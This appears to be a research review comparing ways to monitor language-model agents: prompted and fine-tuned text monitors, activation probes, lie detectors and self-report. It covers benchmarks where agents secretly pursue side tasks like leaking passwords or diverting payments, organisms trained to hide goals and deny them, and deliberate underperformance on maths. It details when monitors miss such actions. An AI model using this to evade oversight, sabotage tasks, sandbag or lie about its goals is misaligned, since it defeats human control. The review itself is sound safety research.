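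Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both failures but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Most of the benefit of the classification training survived when Martin and Roger did it first. Shuffling the two datasets together removed much of that benefit, because the 3,000 classification examples contributed only one token each to the training signal, while the 200,000 instruction examples contributed about 800 million in total. Nearly all these experiments used Qwen3 models. In a preliminary trial with GPT-OSS-20B, which always reasons, the gains with reasoning were small and inconsistent.

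Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, had much less success. They finetuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct to judge whether a model had misbehaved, then tested it on kinds of misbehaviour it had and hadn't been trained on. Training on insecure code cut the share of insecure code that the monitor missed from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of only 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks, where a model exploits a loophole in the task instead of doing what the user wanted. A monitor trained on all 153,581 examples still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before finetuning.

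The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Martin and Roger measured how well a monitor ranks cases, while Yang and colleagues counted errors in fixed yes-or-no verdicts. Finetuning can shift a model's verdicts towards yes or no without damaging its ranking. A shift like this probably explains part of Yang and colleagues' results. Training on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) produced a monitor that missed few cases of almost any kind but raised false alarms on 64% to 93% of good responses. The similarity between tasks may also matter. Cyberattacks and dangerous agent actions have more in common than insecure code and specification gaming do.

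Yan and colleagues designed OwlSight's training data so that it can't learn to ignore the description in its prompt. They pair the same piece of reasoning with different descriptions, and the correct answer depends on the description. To check that this worked, they gave OwlSight the same reasoning with a description that applied and with one that did not. The correct description got the higher score in 94% to 100% of pairs, depending on the kind of behaviour.

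For sabotage, however, OwlSight's average score was 1.00 with the description that applied and 0.83 with the one that did not. It ranked the better-fitting description higher, but a threshold of 0.5 would also have flagged many of the wrong ones.

### Why better prompts stop helping

Storf and colleagues wanted to build a monitor without using real examples of scheming. They had language models write 2,000 transcripts from a written definition, half with scheming and half without. In one method, STRIDE, a model wrote a whole transcript and revised it until another model rated it realistic enough. In the other, Gloom, one model played the agent and another simulated its tools. The researchers chose monitors by their accuracy on these transcripts, then tested them on 7,500 ControlArena runs, split equally among GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

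The selection began with 15 prompts and three monitoring models. The combination that did best on the Gloom transcripts had a partial AUROC of 0.853 on the ControlArena runs, and the one that did best on the STRIDE transcripts had 0.866. Monitors selected entirely on invented transcripts were therefore fairly good at judging real agents. These figures pool all three agents, so they can't show whether one was harder to judge.

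Storf and colleagues then refined the prompts by hand and with automatic optimisers, but made little further progress. Refining by hand on the STRIDE transcripts brought a significant improvement, but their other attempts to improve the best of the 15 prompts either made no clear difference or lowered accuracy on the ControlArena runs. The prompts had apparently begun to fit oddities of the invented transcripts.

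The researchers also tried optimising on real transcripts from 1,000 separate ControlArena runs, in case the invented ones were too narrow or artificial. The resulting monitor scored 0.81, no better than before. However, their search was limited, and the runs covered only some of the test environments.

Prompting could also limit performance, because an instruction that corrects one error may cause another. To test this, Storf and colleagues finetuned an open model, Kimi K2.6, on the 2,000 transcripts. Choosing the best of the 15 prompts had raised its partial AUROC by 0.19 over a basic prompt, and finetuning brought no significant further gain. This was a small pilot with one model and one LoRA configuration. Martin and Roger got clear gains from finetuning on transcripts from the same collection, but they started with single-token answers from Qwen3 models, which probably had more room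 to improve.

The third explanation is that a record of actions doesn't always contain enough evidence. Storf and colleagues found that monitors that could read the agent's reasoning caught some cases where the side task was visible only in that reasoning. This seems the most likely of the three explanations, although none of their experiments tests it in isolation. If it is right, giving a monitor more information would help operators more than rewriting its prompt.

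### Does it matter whose transcripts a monitor reads?

Even a prompted monitor has a threshold for flagging misbehaviour, and it varies with the monitoring model. Yang and colleagues asked 22 language models for yes-or-no verdicts on 3,010 responses, half of which contained misbehaviour. The models missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). This trade-off accounts for about 29% of the variation (the correlation squared), and some monitors made fewer errors of both kinds than others.

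The balance between misses and false alarms also varied with the kind of behaviour being judged. Monitors caught most explicit safety violations but raised many false alarms on the matching good responses. They missed many cases of sycophancy but raised few false alarms there. When Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence for a verdict of misbehaviour, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but also flagged more good responses. A single built-in threshold is therefore unlikely to suit every kind of behaviour, and it may not suit every monitored model.

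Yan and colleagues tested this more directly by running OwlSight, with its threshold kept fixed, on reasoning from Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, two models that had contributed nothing to OwlSight's training. They did the same with two prompted monitors. Their accuracy measure is recall times the share of good cases that the monitor passes, times 100. A coin flip scores 25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. The table gives results with broad descriptions of each behaviour.

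| Monitor | Behaviour | Standard test | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OwlSight | Use of a given skill | 72.3 | 84.9 | 82.3 |
| OwlSight | Sycophancy | 78.5 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OwlSight | Instruction following | 39.3 | 33.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, prompted | Use of a given skill | 70.1 | 23.4 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, prompted | Sycophancy | 24.9 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, prompted | Instruction following | 23.3 | 32.1 | 33.0 |

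For two of these behaviours, OwlSight did at least as well on the new models as on the standard test. Its score for instruction following was already poor and fell to 15.6 on GLM-5.3-Flash, which is worse than chance. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 33.0 on the same reasoning, so the reasoning alone can't explain OwlSight's fall. Overall, OwlSight beat both prompted monitors in 13 of 16 comparisons.

Yan and colleagues prompted GPT-5.6-Luna to act as a monitor without training it on any model's reasoning. Its score for skill use still fell from 70.1 to below 30 when the source of the reasoning changed. A monitor's score can therefore depend on which model wrote the reasoning, even if the monitor hasn't learned any one model's habits. The scores don't show whether the monitor became worse at ranking examples or whether only its threshold no longer suited the new source.

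This test also provides little evidence about serious misbehaviour. The fourth category concerned methods of reasoning on mathematics and science questions, so sycophancy was the only misbehaviour tested. Whether OwlSight can detect sabotage or deception by an unfamiliar model is unknown. Even on the standard test, if the two kinds of error were equally common, its average of 66.8 would correspond to about 82% recall and an 18% false-positive rate, which is far too high for detecting rare events.

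In January 2026, METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, which pairs many agents with many prompted monitors. Each agent had to complete an ordinary software task and a hidden side task without alerting the monitor. METR set a separate threshold for each agent-monitor pair so that the monitor flagged 5% of the agent's innocent runs. This removes one source of error that Yan and colleagues left in, but also makes each monitor's threshold model-specific.

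Large differences between agents remained. METR's corrected figures, from July 2026, give the share of successful side tasks that monitors caught, averaged over all the monitors:

| Agent | Reasoning hidden from monitors | Reasoning visible to monitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% (summaries only) |

Much of GPT-5's apparent advantage disappears when monitors can read its reasoning, which fits the idea that actions alone often contain too little evidence. METR warns that the two agents' figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different selections of runs.

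Capability also mattered. METR measures it by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more side tasks, and agents with longer time horizons were better at completing them unnoticed. When the agents' reasoning was hidden, they tended to escape detection more often the further their time horizon exceeded the monitor's. A text monitor can therefore also become less effective if a much more capable model replaces the one it was monitoring.

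Weak monitors sometimes missed the side task. More capable ones often noticed the unrelated action but judged it harmless, so the failures stem partly from what a monitor treats as normal.

The evaluation used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and newer models have since overtaken all the ones it used. Its thresholds were also uncertain because, with 120 innocent runs, a 5% false-positive rate depends on about six of them. In the worst cases, the confidence interval for the share of runs that went uncaught was about 50 percentage points wide.

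### An early detector that carried over

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first lie detectors to work across models. After the suspected model makes a statement, it is asked up to 48 fixed, unrelated yes-or-no questions. Some are about lying in general, some are about simple facts and some have no sensible answer. A logistic regression then uses the answers to estimate whether the statement was a lie. The method needs no access to activations, but whoever runs it must be able to continue the conversation and reset it after each question.

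Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their lie detector only on GPT-3.5, which they had instructed to lie or tell the truth, and applied it to other models without changing its weights. Its AUROC was 0.88 on Alpaca-7B and 0.80 on Vicuna-7B. It also worked on most models that they had finetuned to lie. It scored between 0.75 and 1.00 on four versions of LLaMA-30B, and between 0.87 and 1.00 on four of five versions of LLaMA-7B. On the fifth it scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. They could not explain why the detector transferred so well. They also noted that some of their tests would have needed a different threshold, which an operator could set only with labelled examples.

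This approach did worse in later tests. Cooney and colleagues report that detectors of this type had earlier scored close to chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of instructed and trained lies. In their own tests, such a detector worked well on models instructed to lie, but its median balanced accuracy was only 0.50 on their finetuned model organisms.

The 2023 detector's scores closely tracked how likely a model was to lie again in its next answers. The organisms lie mainly about one hidden behaviour, so unrelated questions may reveal little about them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the original detector had an AUROC of 0.98 on models instructed to lie about a single topic.

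A prompted language model that read the organisms' reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed what they believed, which gave that monitor an advantage it might not have with other models.

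## Which kind catches more when the model is known?

On the same transcripts, the best probes have usually caught more misbehaviour than text monitors that read only an agent's actions, at least when the operator can tolerate very few false alarms. The main evidence comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who ran both kinds of monitor on three large agents. Their text monitors had less information than the probes, which probably explains part of the difference.

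### Probes against text monitors

The tests came from two collections of agent tasks. In SHADE-Arena, each agent ran 14 scenarios 50 times, and half the runs included a hidden side task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and the side task is to also send $5,000 to a stranger. BashArena has 628 system-administration tasks. Each agent did every task once honestly and once with each of four side tasks, which included disabling a firewall and leaking passwords. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as bad, and all other steps, including those in honest runs, counted as good.

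Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four probe designs. The simplest averages six logistic regressions, one per layer, and a variant replaces the regressions with small neural networks. Both use activations from a single token. The third design, EFC, covers several tokens. It condenses the activations from all six layers at each token into short vectors, then uses the average of these vectors and how their entries vary together. The fourth, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. It has about 7 million parameters for most of the models.

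The text monitors were language models that read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors.

The monitors differed much more at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the EFC probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor running Kimi K3. On BashArena, EFC and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored the same steps from that Qwen agent with nearly equal AUROCs (0.980 and 0.976), but EFC caught 73% of the bad steps and Haiku caught 35%.

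The lead was less consistent when more false alarms were allowed. For each agent, the table shows recall on SHADE-Arena for the probe that did best at a 1% false-alarm rate and for two commercial text monitors.

| Agent | Best probe, 1% false positives | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1% | Best probe, 5% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 5% | Claude Haiku 5.5, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 0% | 93.6% | 77.0% | 72.6% |
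| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 0% | 78.9% | 84.8% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 65.1% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 85.0% |

At a 5% false alarm rate, at least one text monitor beat the probe on two of the three agents. That rate is too high for scoring every step of a long task, and even 1% may be. Honest BashArena runs by the Qwen agent averaged about 78 steps, so a 1% rate per step would produce nearly one false alarm per run on average.

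Probes also tend to work better on more capable models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 14% of bad steps by the smallest Qwen model, which has 2 billion parameters, and 75% of those by the 27-billion-parameter version. When Cooney and colleagues instructed 31 models to lie, all four of their detectors tended to do better on the more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

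### How fair was the comparison?

Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the agents' reasoning from the text monitors, so their results apply only to monitors that see actions alone. Side tasks would be much easier to detect if the monitor could read the agent planning them.

The text monitors also lacked the agent's system prompt, which described the side task and told the agent to hide it. The probes read activations that the model had computed with this prompt in its context. The probes couldn't have succeeded just by recognising the prompt, since about a third of the good steps from the largest Qwen agent came from side-task runs before the side task began. But the prompt could still have helped the model recognise which of its actions served the side task. A deployed model that misbehaved on its own initiative would have no such instructions in its context.

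Refusals also handicapped commercial monitors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score 3,434 of the Qwen agent's 21,720 steps because Anthropic's safety filter blocked the requests. It refused about half of the bad steps and 5% of the good ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted each refusal as the highest possible suspicion score, which makes sense because refusals were much more common on bad steps. But this gave 5% of good steps the top score, so no threshold could keep false positives to 1%.

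GPT-6.1 Sol was rarely blocked on SHADE-Arena. It has two zeros in the table because it often gave the maximum score of 100. A finer scale might have prevented those zeros without making the monitor better at understanding transcripts. Kimi K3 refused none of the SHADE-Arena steps it scored, so it gives the cleaner comparison.

The figures for the best probe are also somewhat too high, because an operator would have to choose a design before seeing the test results. On held-out examples like those used in training, the axial probe had the lowest error for all three agents. An operator who chose it for that reason would have caught 50.3% of the Qwen agent's bad steps on SHADE-Arena at a 1% false-positive rate, instead of the 73.0% that EFC caught. The lead over Kimi K3 would have shrunk to about 2 to 5 points. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the axial probe caught 29.9%, while the simple average of logistic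 regressions caught 45.6%.

Little of the probes' lead comes from knowledge of any one model's quirks, because their training set, FIBS, was almost entirely off-policy and the same for all nine models. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on the largest Qwen model, and those settings were also the best or second best in seven of eight combinations of another model and a probe design. Only the fitted weights and the threshold were specific to each model. None of the text monitors had a description of the agent's known faults. The comparison is therefore evidence for reading activations, but it doesn't show how much a monitor gains from examples of one model's own misbehaviour.

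### When two models write the same thing

In some cases, a text monitor could not match a model-specific one, however capable it was. In the clearest case, two model organisms give identical denials, one a lie and the other true.

Let T be everything a text monitor reads, and suppose that T has the same distribution for lies as for honest answers. The monitor calculates its score S from T, perhaps with some randomness, so the scores have the same distribution too. For every threshold t,

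Pr(S ≥ t | lie) = Pr(S ≥ t | honest)

The left side is recall and the right side is the false-positive rate. The monitor flags the same share of honest answers as of lies, whatever that share is, so its AUROC is 0.5. A more capable monitor would do no better. The axial probe, which reads activations instead, caught 94% of the lies in this test and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

The argument applies only to monitors that are given only the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled the hidden-goal tests by giving a language model each organism's answers and a description of its hidden goal. The description let the labelling model identify a denial as a lie without reading any activations. A text monitor can therefore distinguish a lie from an identically worded honest denial if its prompt contains the right fact about each model. In an investigation, though, that fact is usually what the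 developer is trying to find out.

Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor had flagged by reading the organisms' reasoning, then removed that reasoning before running the probes. The test shows that a probe can work without seeing the reasoning, but every lie in the test had been evident there.

Unlike these denials, most harmful actions leave evidence in the transcript. For example, a good text monitor can compare a transfer to an unknown account with what the user requested. The argument from identical text matters most for questions about a model's goals, beliefs and motives.

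Even when the text contains enough evidence, a general monitor may share the monitored model's blind spots. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. They imagined an operator with access only to other Chinese models, which would not flag the same falsehoods. Their probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers from their text alone, so a text monitor without the same blind spot could also detect these falsehoods. The test was also easier than ordinary use because it left out the 81% to 92% of answers that Haiku had not rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful.

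### Can a probe find a hidden goal?

The eight organisms in the hidden-goal tests denied both goals they had and goals they did not have. A good monitor should give the false denials a higher score. The table compares the axial probe's performance without the reasoning to that of a baseline that uses the model's own report. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Probe recall | Self-report recall |
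|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Overpraises work by Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Presents itself too favourably | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
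| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Answers maths questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The AUROCs are mostly good, but for six of the eight organisms the probe missed more than half of the lies at this threshold. It is more useful for deciding which answers to investigate than for showing that a model doesn't lie.

Self-report did about as well overall. To calculate it, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of its two possible replies:

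s = log p(No) − log p(Yes)

Self-report can help detect lies even when the model always answers "Yes", because the probability of "No" may be higher after a lie than after an honest answer. The median AUROC was 0.913 for self-report and 0.908 for the probe, and the median recall was 39% and 40% respectively. Self-report requires access to the model's output probabilities, but it needs no trained probe and uses labelled examples only to set a threshold. A developer who wants to ask a model about hidden goals should therefore try self-report first. But when agents pursued side tasks, the best probe caught more of them than self-report did on all three large models, at a 1% false-positive rate.

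The Bird Labs organism shows another limit. Its training tied the hidden goal to one line of the system prompt. The model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers about graphics processors when that line described the user as a business customer, and never when it described the user as being on the free tier. When asked about the goal with the free-tier line in place, the model denied it, and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.75, with 2% recall at a 2% false-positive rate.

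The probe may be right here. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. But a developer who questioned the model only in this mode could wrongly conclude that it was safe. To find the goal, they would need to reproduce the conditions in which the model pursues it.

### An earlier study that found little

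In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They tested 13 model organisms with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, built on two Qwen models. For each kind, they wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and how the model should deny it. They ran the model with this prompt on about 2,000 questions, had another language model make small corrections to the answers, and finetuned the original model on the corrected answers without the prompt.

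Cooney and colleagues doubted that older organisms believed the opposite of what they said, so they tested whether a supposed belief affected tasks outside the training data. For example, an organism that secretly believes the user is a woman should choose feminine word endings when it translates the user's sentences into French. On such tasks, their gender organisms acted on the learned belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. An earlier organism from other researchers, trained to believe that the user was a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

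These tests make it more likely that the organisms hold the beliefs they deny, but they don't prove it. The organisms' training included written reasoning about the hidden behaviour, so a model might have learned to produce that reasoning even if it doesn't reflect what happens inside the model. If some of the supposed lies were sincere, even a perfect lie detector would appear to miss them.

The detectors' scores carried some useful signal despite their low balanced accuracy on these organisms. The median AUROC was 0.75 for both Cooney and colleagues' own probe and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, and 0.62 for the unrelated-questions detector. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, even though its classifications were close to useless. At least part of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which was set using the models' responses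 to ordinary instructions.

Hollinsworth and colleagues replied in October with a comparison on the seven newer organisms. They trained a separate axial probe for each organism and used Cooney and colleagues' measure, which compares lies with honest answers to control questions.

| Organisms | Cooney and colleagues' probe, AUROC | Axial probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Four from the AuditBench family | about 0.74 | 0.91 |
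| Two that assume the user's gender | about 0.83 | 0.95 |
| One that underperforms at maths | about 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The probe's design explains a large part of the improvement. When Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same data to train linear probes that read one layer and one token, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The training data probably helped too, since FIBS covers 28 families of examples, while the earlier probe was trained on lies about which country a city is in. But the two studies also used different questions and honest answers, and the older figures average over two base models, so the remaining gain has no single clear cause.

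In this comparison, the axial probe also had the organism's reasoning in its context, and the hidden goal was written there explicitly. In the tests without reasoning, its AUROCs on the gender organisms were 0.81 and 0.83, no better than the earlier probe's 0.83. Those tests used different honest answers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some of the gain on these two organisms came from the reasoning text. For the four AuditBench organisms, AUROCs stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 without the reasoning, so the reasoning text doesn't explain the probe's results there.

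Neither study did well on the maths organism. Cooney and colleagues found that it reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, so the behaviour was well established. But a question about its goals contains no maths, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught the denials much more reliably after the conversation had included an example of the behaviour. The model may represent its goal clearly only when it is doing maths. If so, choosing better questions would help more than improving the probe.

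The later results weaken the claim that probes can't detect hidden goals, but they don't overturn Cooney and colleagues' broader conclusion that no current detector can support a confident statement about what a model believes. Median recall is 40%, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that an answer is honest.

### What more information does for a text monitor

The most useful addition to a text monitor is usually the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined reasoning models given misleading hints. A monitor that read only the final answer missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. For two of the models, Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, it missed more than 90%. The answer alone mentioned the hint in only 0.5% of cases. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint, so no extra text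 from the model would have helped.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that run their input through the same layers several times. Monitors that read only final answers did much worse than monitors that read the reasoning, and on some tasks the gap widened as the model used more loops. In several examples from one small model, the final answers became shorter and stopped explaining how they depended on a cue in the prompt, although the reasoning still did.

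*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) sets out when reasoning can help. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the model's final action and Y the property that the monitor is trying to detect. The benefit of reading the reasoning as well as the prompt is

δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt

where α is the monitor's accuracy with each kind of input. A necessary condition is that the conditional mutual information I(Z; O | X) is above zero, which means that the reasoning gives some information about the action beyond what the prompt gives. If a model's reasoning has no connection with what it then does, reading it won't help predict whether the action will be bad.

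For a monitor that already reads the action, the relevant quantity is I(Z; Y | X, O), the information that reasoning adds about misbehaviour once the prompt and action are known. This is zero if the action alone shows whether the agent misbehaved, as when it copies a password file to an outside server. It is large for the two identical denials, where only the reasoning distinguishes the liar. Reasoning should therefore help most in the cases where probes have their clearest advantage.

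Real monitors can't always ignore unhelpful information the way an ideal monitor could. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that keeping the agent's earlier reasoning in context lowered their probes' AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest Nemotron model, and by less on the next size up. On the largest, it changed AUROC by less than 0.02.

They also tested how extra information affected Claude Haiku 5.5's labelling of agents' steps. This was easier than monitoring because Haiku had a description of the side task. They chose steps on which different versions of the labelling had disagreed, then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to decide the label using the full transcript and the reasoning. On a representative SHADE-Arena sample, Haiku's original labels matched Opus's on 9 of 40 disputed steps. Asking Haiku again with the same information gave 12 matches, and adding the agent's reasoning for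 that step gave 22. On BashArena, the reasoning made little difference, giving 20 matches compared with 18 for asking again without it.

Those steps were unusually difficult. Across all SHADE-Arena steps, the labels Haiku gave with the reasoning matched its original ones about 97% of the time. Extra information therefore changed few labels overall, but on SHADE-Arena it mattered for the ambiguous steps, where help is most useful to a monitor.

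The best evidence on text monitors that read a model's reasoning comes from separate experiments. In Cooney and colleagues' hidden-behaviour tests, such a monitor beat their probe. METR's monitors caught 28 percentage points more of GPT-5's side tasks when they could read its reasoning. That gain is about as large as the EFC probe's lead over Kimi K3 on the largest Qwen agent. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a text monitor with readable reasoning might close much of the gap with the probe.

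## Does a model-specific monitor survive finetuning?

A probe's advantage over a text monitor matters little if it disappears the next time developers change the model. Quantization rarely reduces a probe's accuracy, but even light finetuning often does. The information the probe used usually remains somewhere in the activations, so developers can recover most of the lost accuracy if they notice the loss.

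### 2,520 tests of frozen probes

The main evidence is a benchmark Duan published in June 2026. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four tasks. The harmfulness probes detect harmful requests, and the privacy probes detect text containing personal information. The high-stakes probes separate high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones in artificial examples. The refusal probes separate unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound alarming. All the probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt. At each of six layers, Duan trained five probes on different samples of the training data.

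Duan then froze the probes and changed the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA finetunings, one each on general instructions, safety behaviour and removing personal information from text. Another three merged these LoRA updates into the model's weights. The twelfth, QLoRA, applied safety finetuning to a model already quantized to 4 bits. Some quantized versions of Gemma weren't available, which left 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample.

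| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five forms) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

About one in seven finetuned cases ended below 0.70, the level at which Duan considered a probe unusable. The merged and unmerged versions of LoRA gave almost identical results, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the developer runs the model. Three separate rounds of safety finetuning did similar damage, so the cause is probably not one unlucky training run.

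The evidence is narrower than the number of cases suggests. Apart from the merged copies and repeat runs, all the finetuned cases come from eight finetuned models, four for each original. The 43% figure also counts every layer equally, whereas an operator would choose a good one. *NeuroFilter* (2026) suggests that the choice of layer matters. Probes moved from Qwen 2.5 7B to its instruction-tuned version kept high accuracy at several later layers, but lost some accuracy at most layers. The paper recommends retraining probes after finetuning, since training them takes little compute.

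The table doesn't establish Duan's conclusion that QLoRA is especially damaging, because the QLoRA row covers only safety finetuning, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of finetuning. Some of the gap could come from this difference in training data.

### Why privacy probes failed most

The differences between tasks were as large as those between updates. These figures cover all twelve updates.

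| Probe | Median AUROC before | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

A third of the cases behind each row involve quantization, which caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. Among finetuned models alone, at least 82% of privacy probes must therefore have lost 0.05 or more. The high-stakes row also shows that a small loss of AUROC can hide a large loss of recall. These probes had a median AUROC loss of only 0.014 but lost almost 12 points of recall at a strict threshold.

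According to Duan, the gap between quantization and finetuning exists because quantization methods are designed to keep a model's outputs the same, which also seems to leave its activations nearly unchanged. Finetuning isn't designed to do this, and even a small LoRA update can move the information that a probe reads.

For the privacy probes, Duan suggests two further reasons. First, the probes detect a narrow feature, the presence of actual personal details in otherwise similar text, which a model may represent in directions that finetuning easily disturbs. Second, two of the seven finetuning conditions trained the models to rewrite exactly this kind of text. But training on a behaviour doesn't always break the probe for it. The refusal probes stayed accurate after safety finetuning. The privacy probes also started with the lowest AUROC, so they needed the smallest drop to reach 0.70.

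Refusal probes may not be as stable on other models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* used the same XSTest prompts and found that standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after light finetuning on refusals. "Anchored" probes, which are designed to be portable, lost less.

### How a probe fails when the information is intact

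In 42 cases, Duan trained a new probe on the finetuned model's activations. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so finetuning had mostly moved the information rather than destroyed it. Duan calls this representational drift. *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, reached a compatible conclusion by another method, finding that features extracted from a base model (one without instruction training) remain relevant after finetuning but activate in different patterns.

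A simple example shows how drift lowers accuracy. Suppose the activations of good and bad cases form two round clouds whose centres are 1 unit apart, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The probe reads positions along the line between the centres. If the scores follow normal distributions, its AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the centres along the probe's direction, divided by the standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here d = 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the AUROC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

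Now suppose finetuning rotates the line between the centres by 60 degrees. The centres are still 1 unit apart, so a newly trained probe would again reach an AUROC of 0.92. But the frozen probe still measures along the old direction, along which the centres are cos 60° = 0.5 units apart. That halves d to 1, and the AUROC falls to Φ(0.71) = 0.76.

Real activations don't fit this formula exactly. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used it to predict how well probes trained on four base models would work on finetuned successors. The line between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On the successors that had rotated most, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Movement at right angles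 to a probe's weights doesn't change its output, so part of the rotation probably had no effect. The angle is a poor guide to whether a probe still works, so developers should test the probe itself.

### Repair without new labels

If the information has only moved, a developer can try to move it back. This requires the old model, or saved activations from it, and some unlabelled text. The developer runs the same text through both versions, which gives pairs of an old activation hᵢ and a new one h′ᵢ, and then looks for a matrix A that turns the new activations into the old ones. One common way is to minimise

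Σ ‖A h′ᵢ − hᵢ‖²

The monitor then applies the original probe to A h′ instead of h′. In the example above, A would rotate the clouds back by 60 degrees, and the probe's AUROC would return to 0.92.

Duan tried this kind of realignment on 216 cases. In 105 of them the probe had not become stale, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. The standard for success was lenient: a repair had to recover only half of the lost AUROC or bring it back above 0.70. But recovery was often almost complete. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before finetuning, and harmfulness probes slightly exceeded their original score. When Duan used random rotations or shuffled the pairs before fitting the map, the probes became much worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two versions.

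### The threshold can fail when AUROC doesn't

Duan's criteria for a stale probe use AUROC, so they can fail to detect that a threshold no longer works. In the example with the two clouds, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate catches 37% of the bad cases. If finetuning adds 0.5 to every score, the ranking is unchanged and the AUROC stays at 0.92, but the false-positive rate rises to 9%. If finetuning instead subtracts 0.5 from every score, the AUROC is also unchanged, but the threshold catches only 9% of the bad cases.

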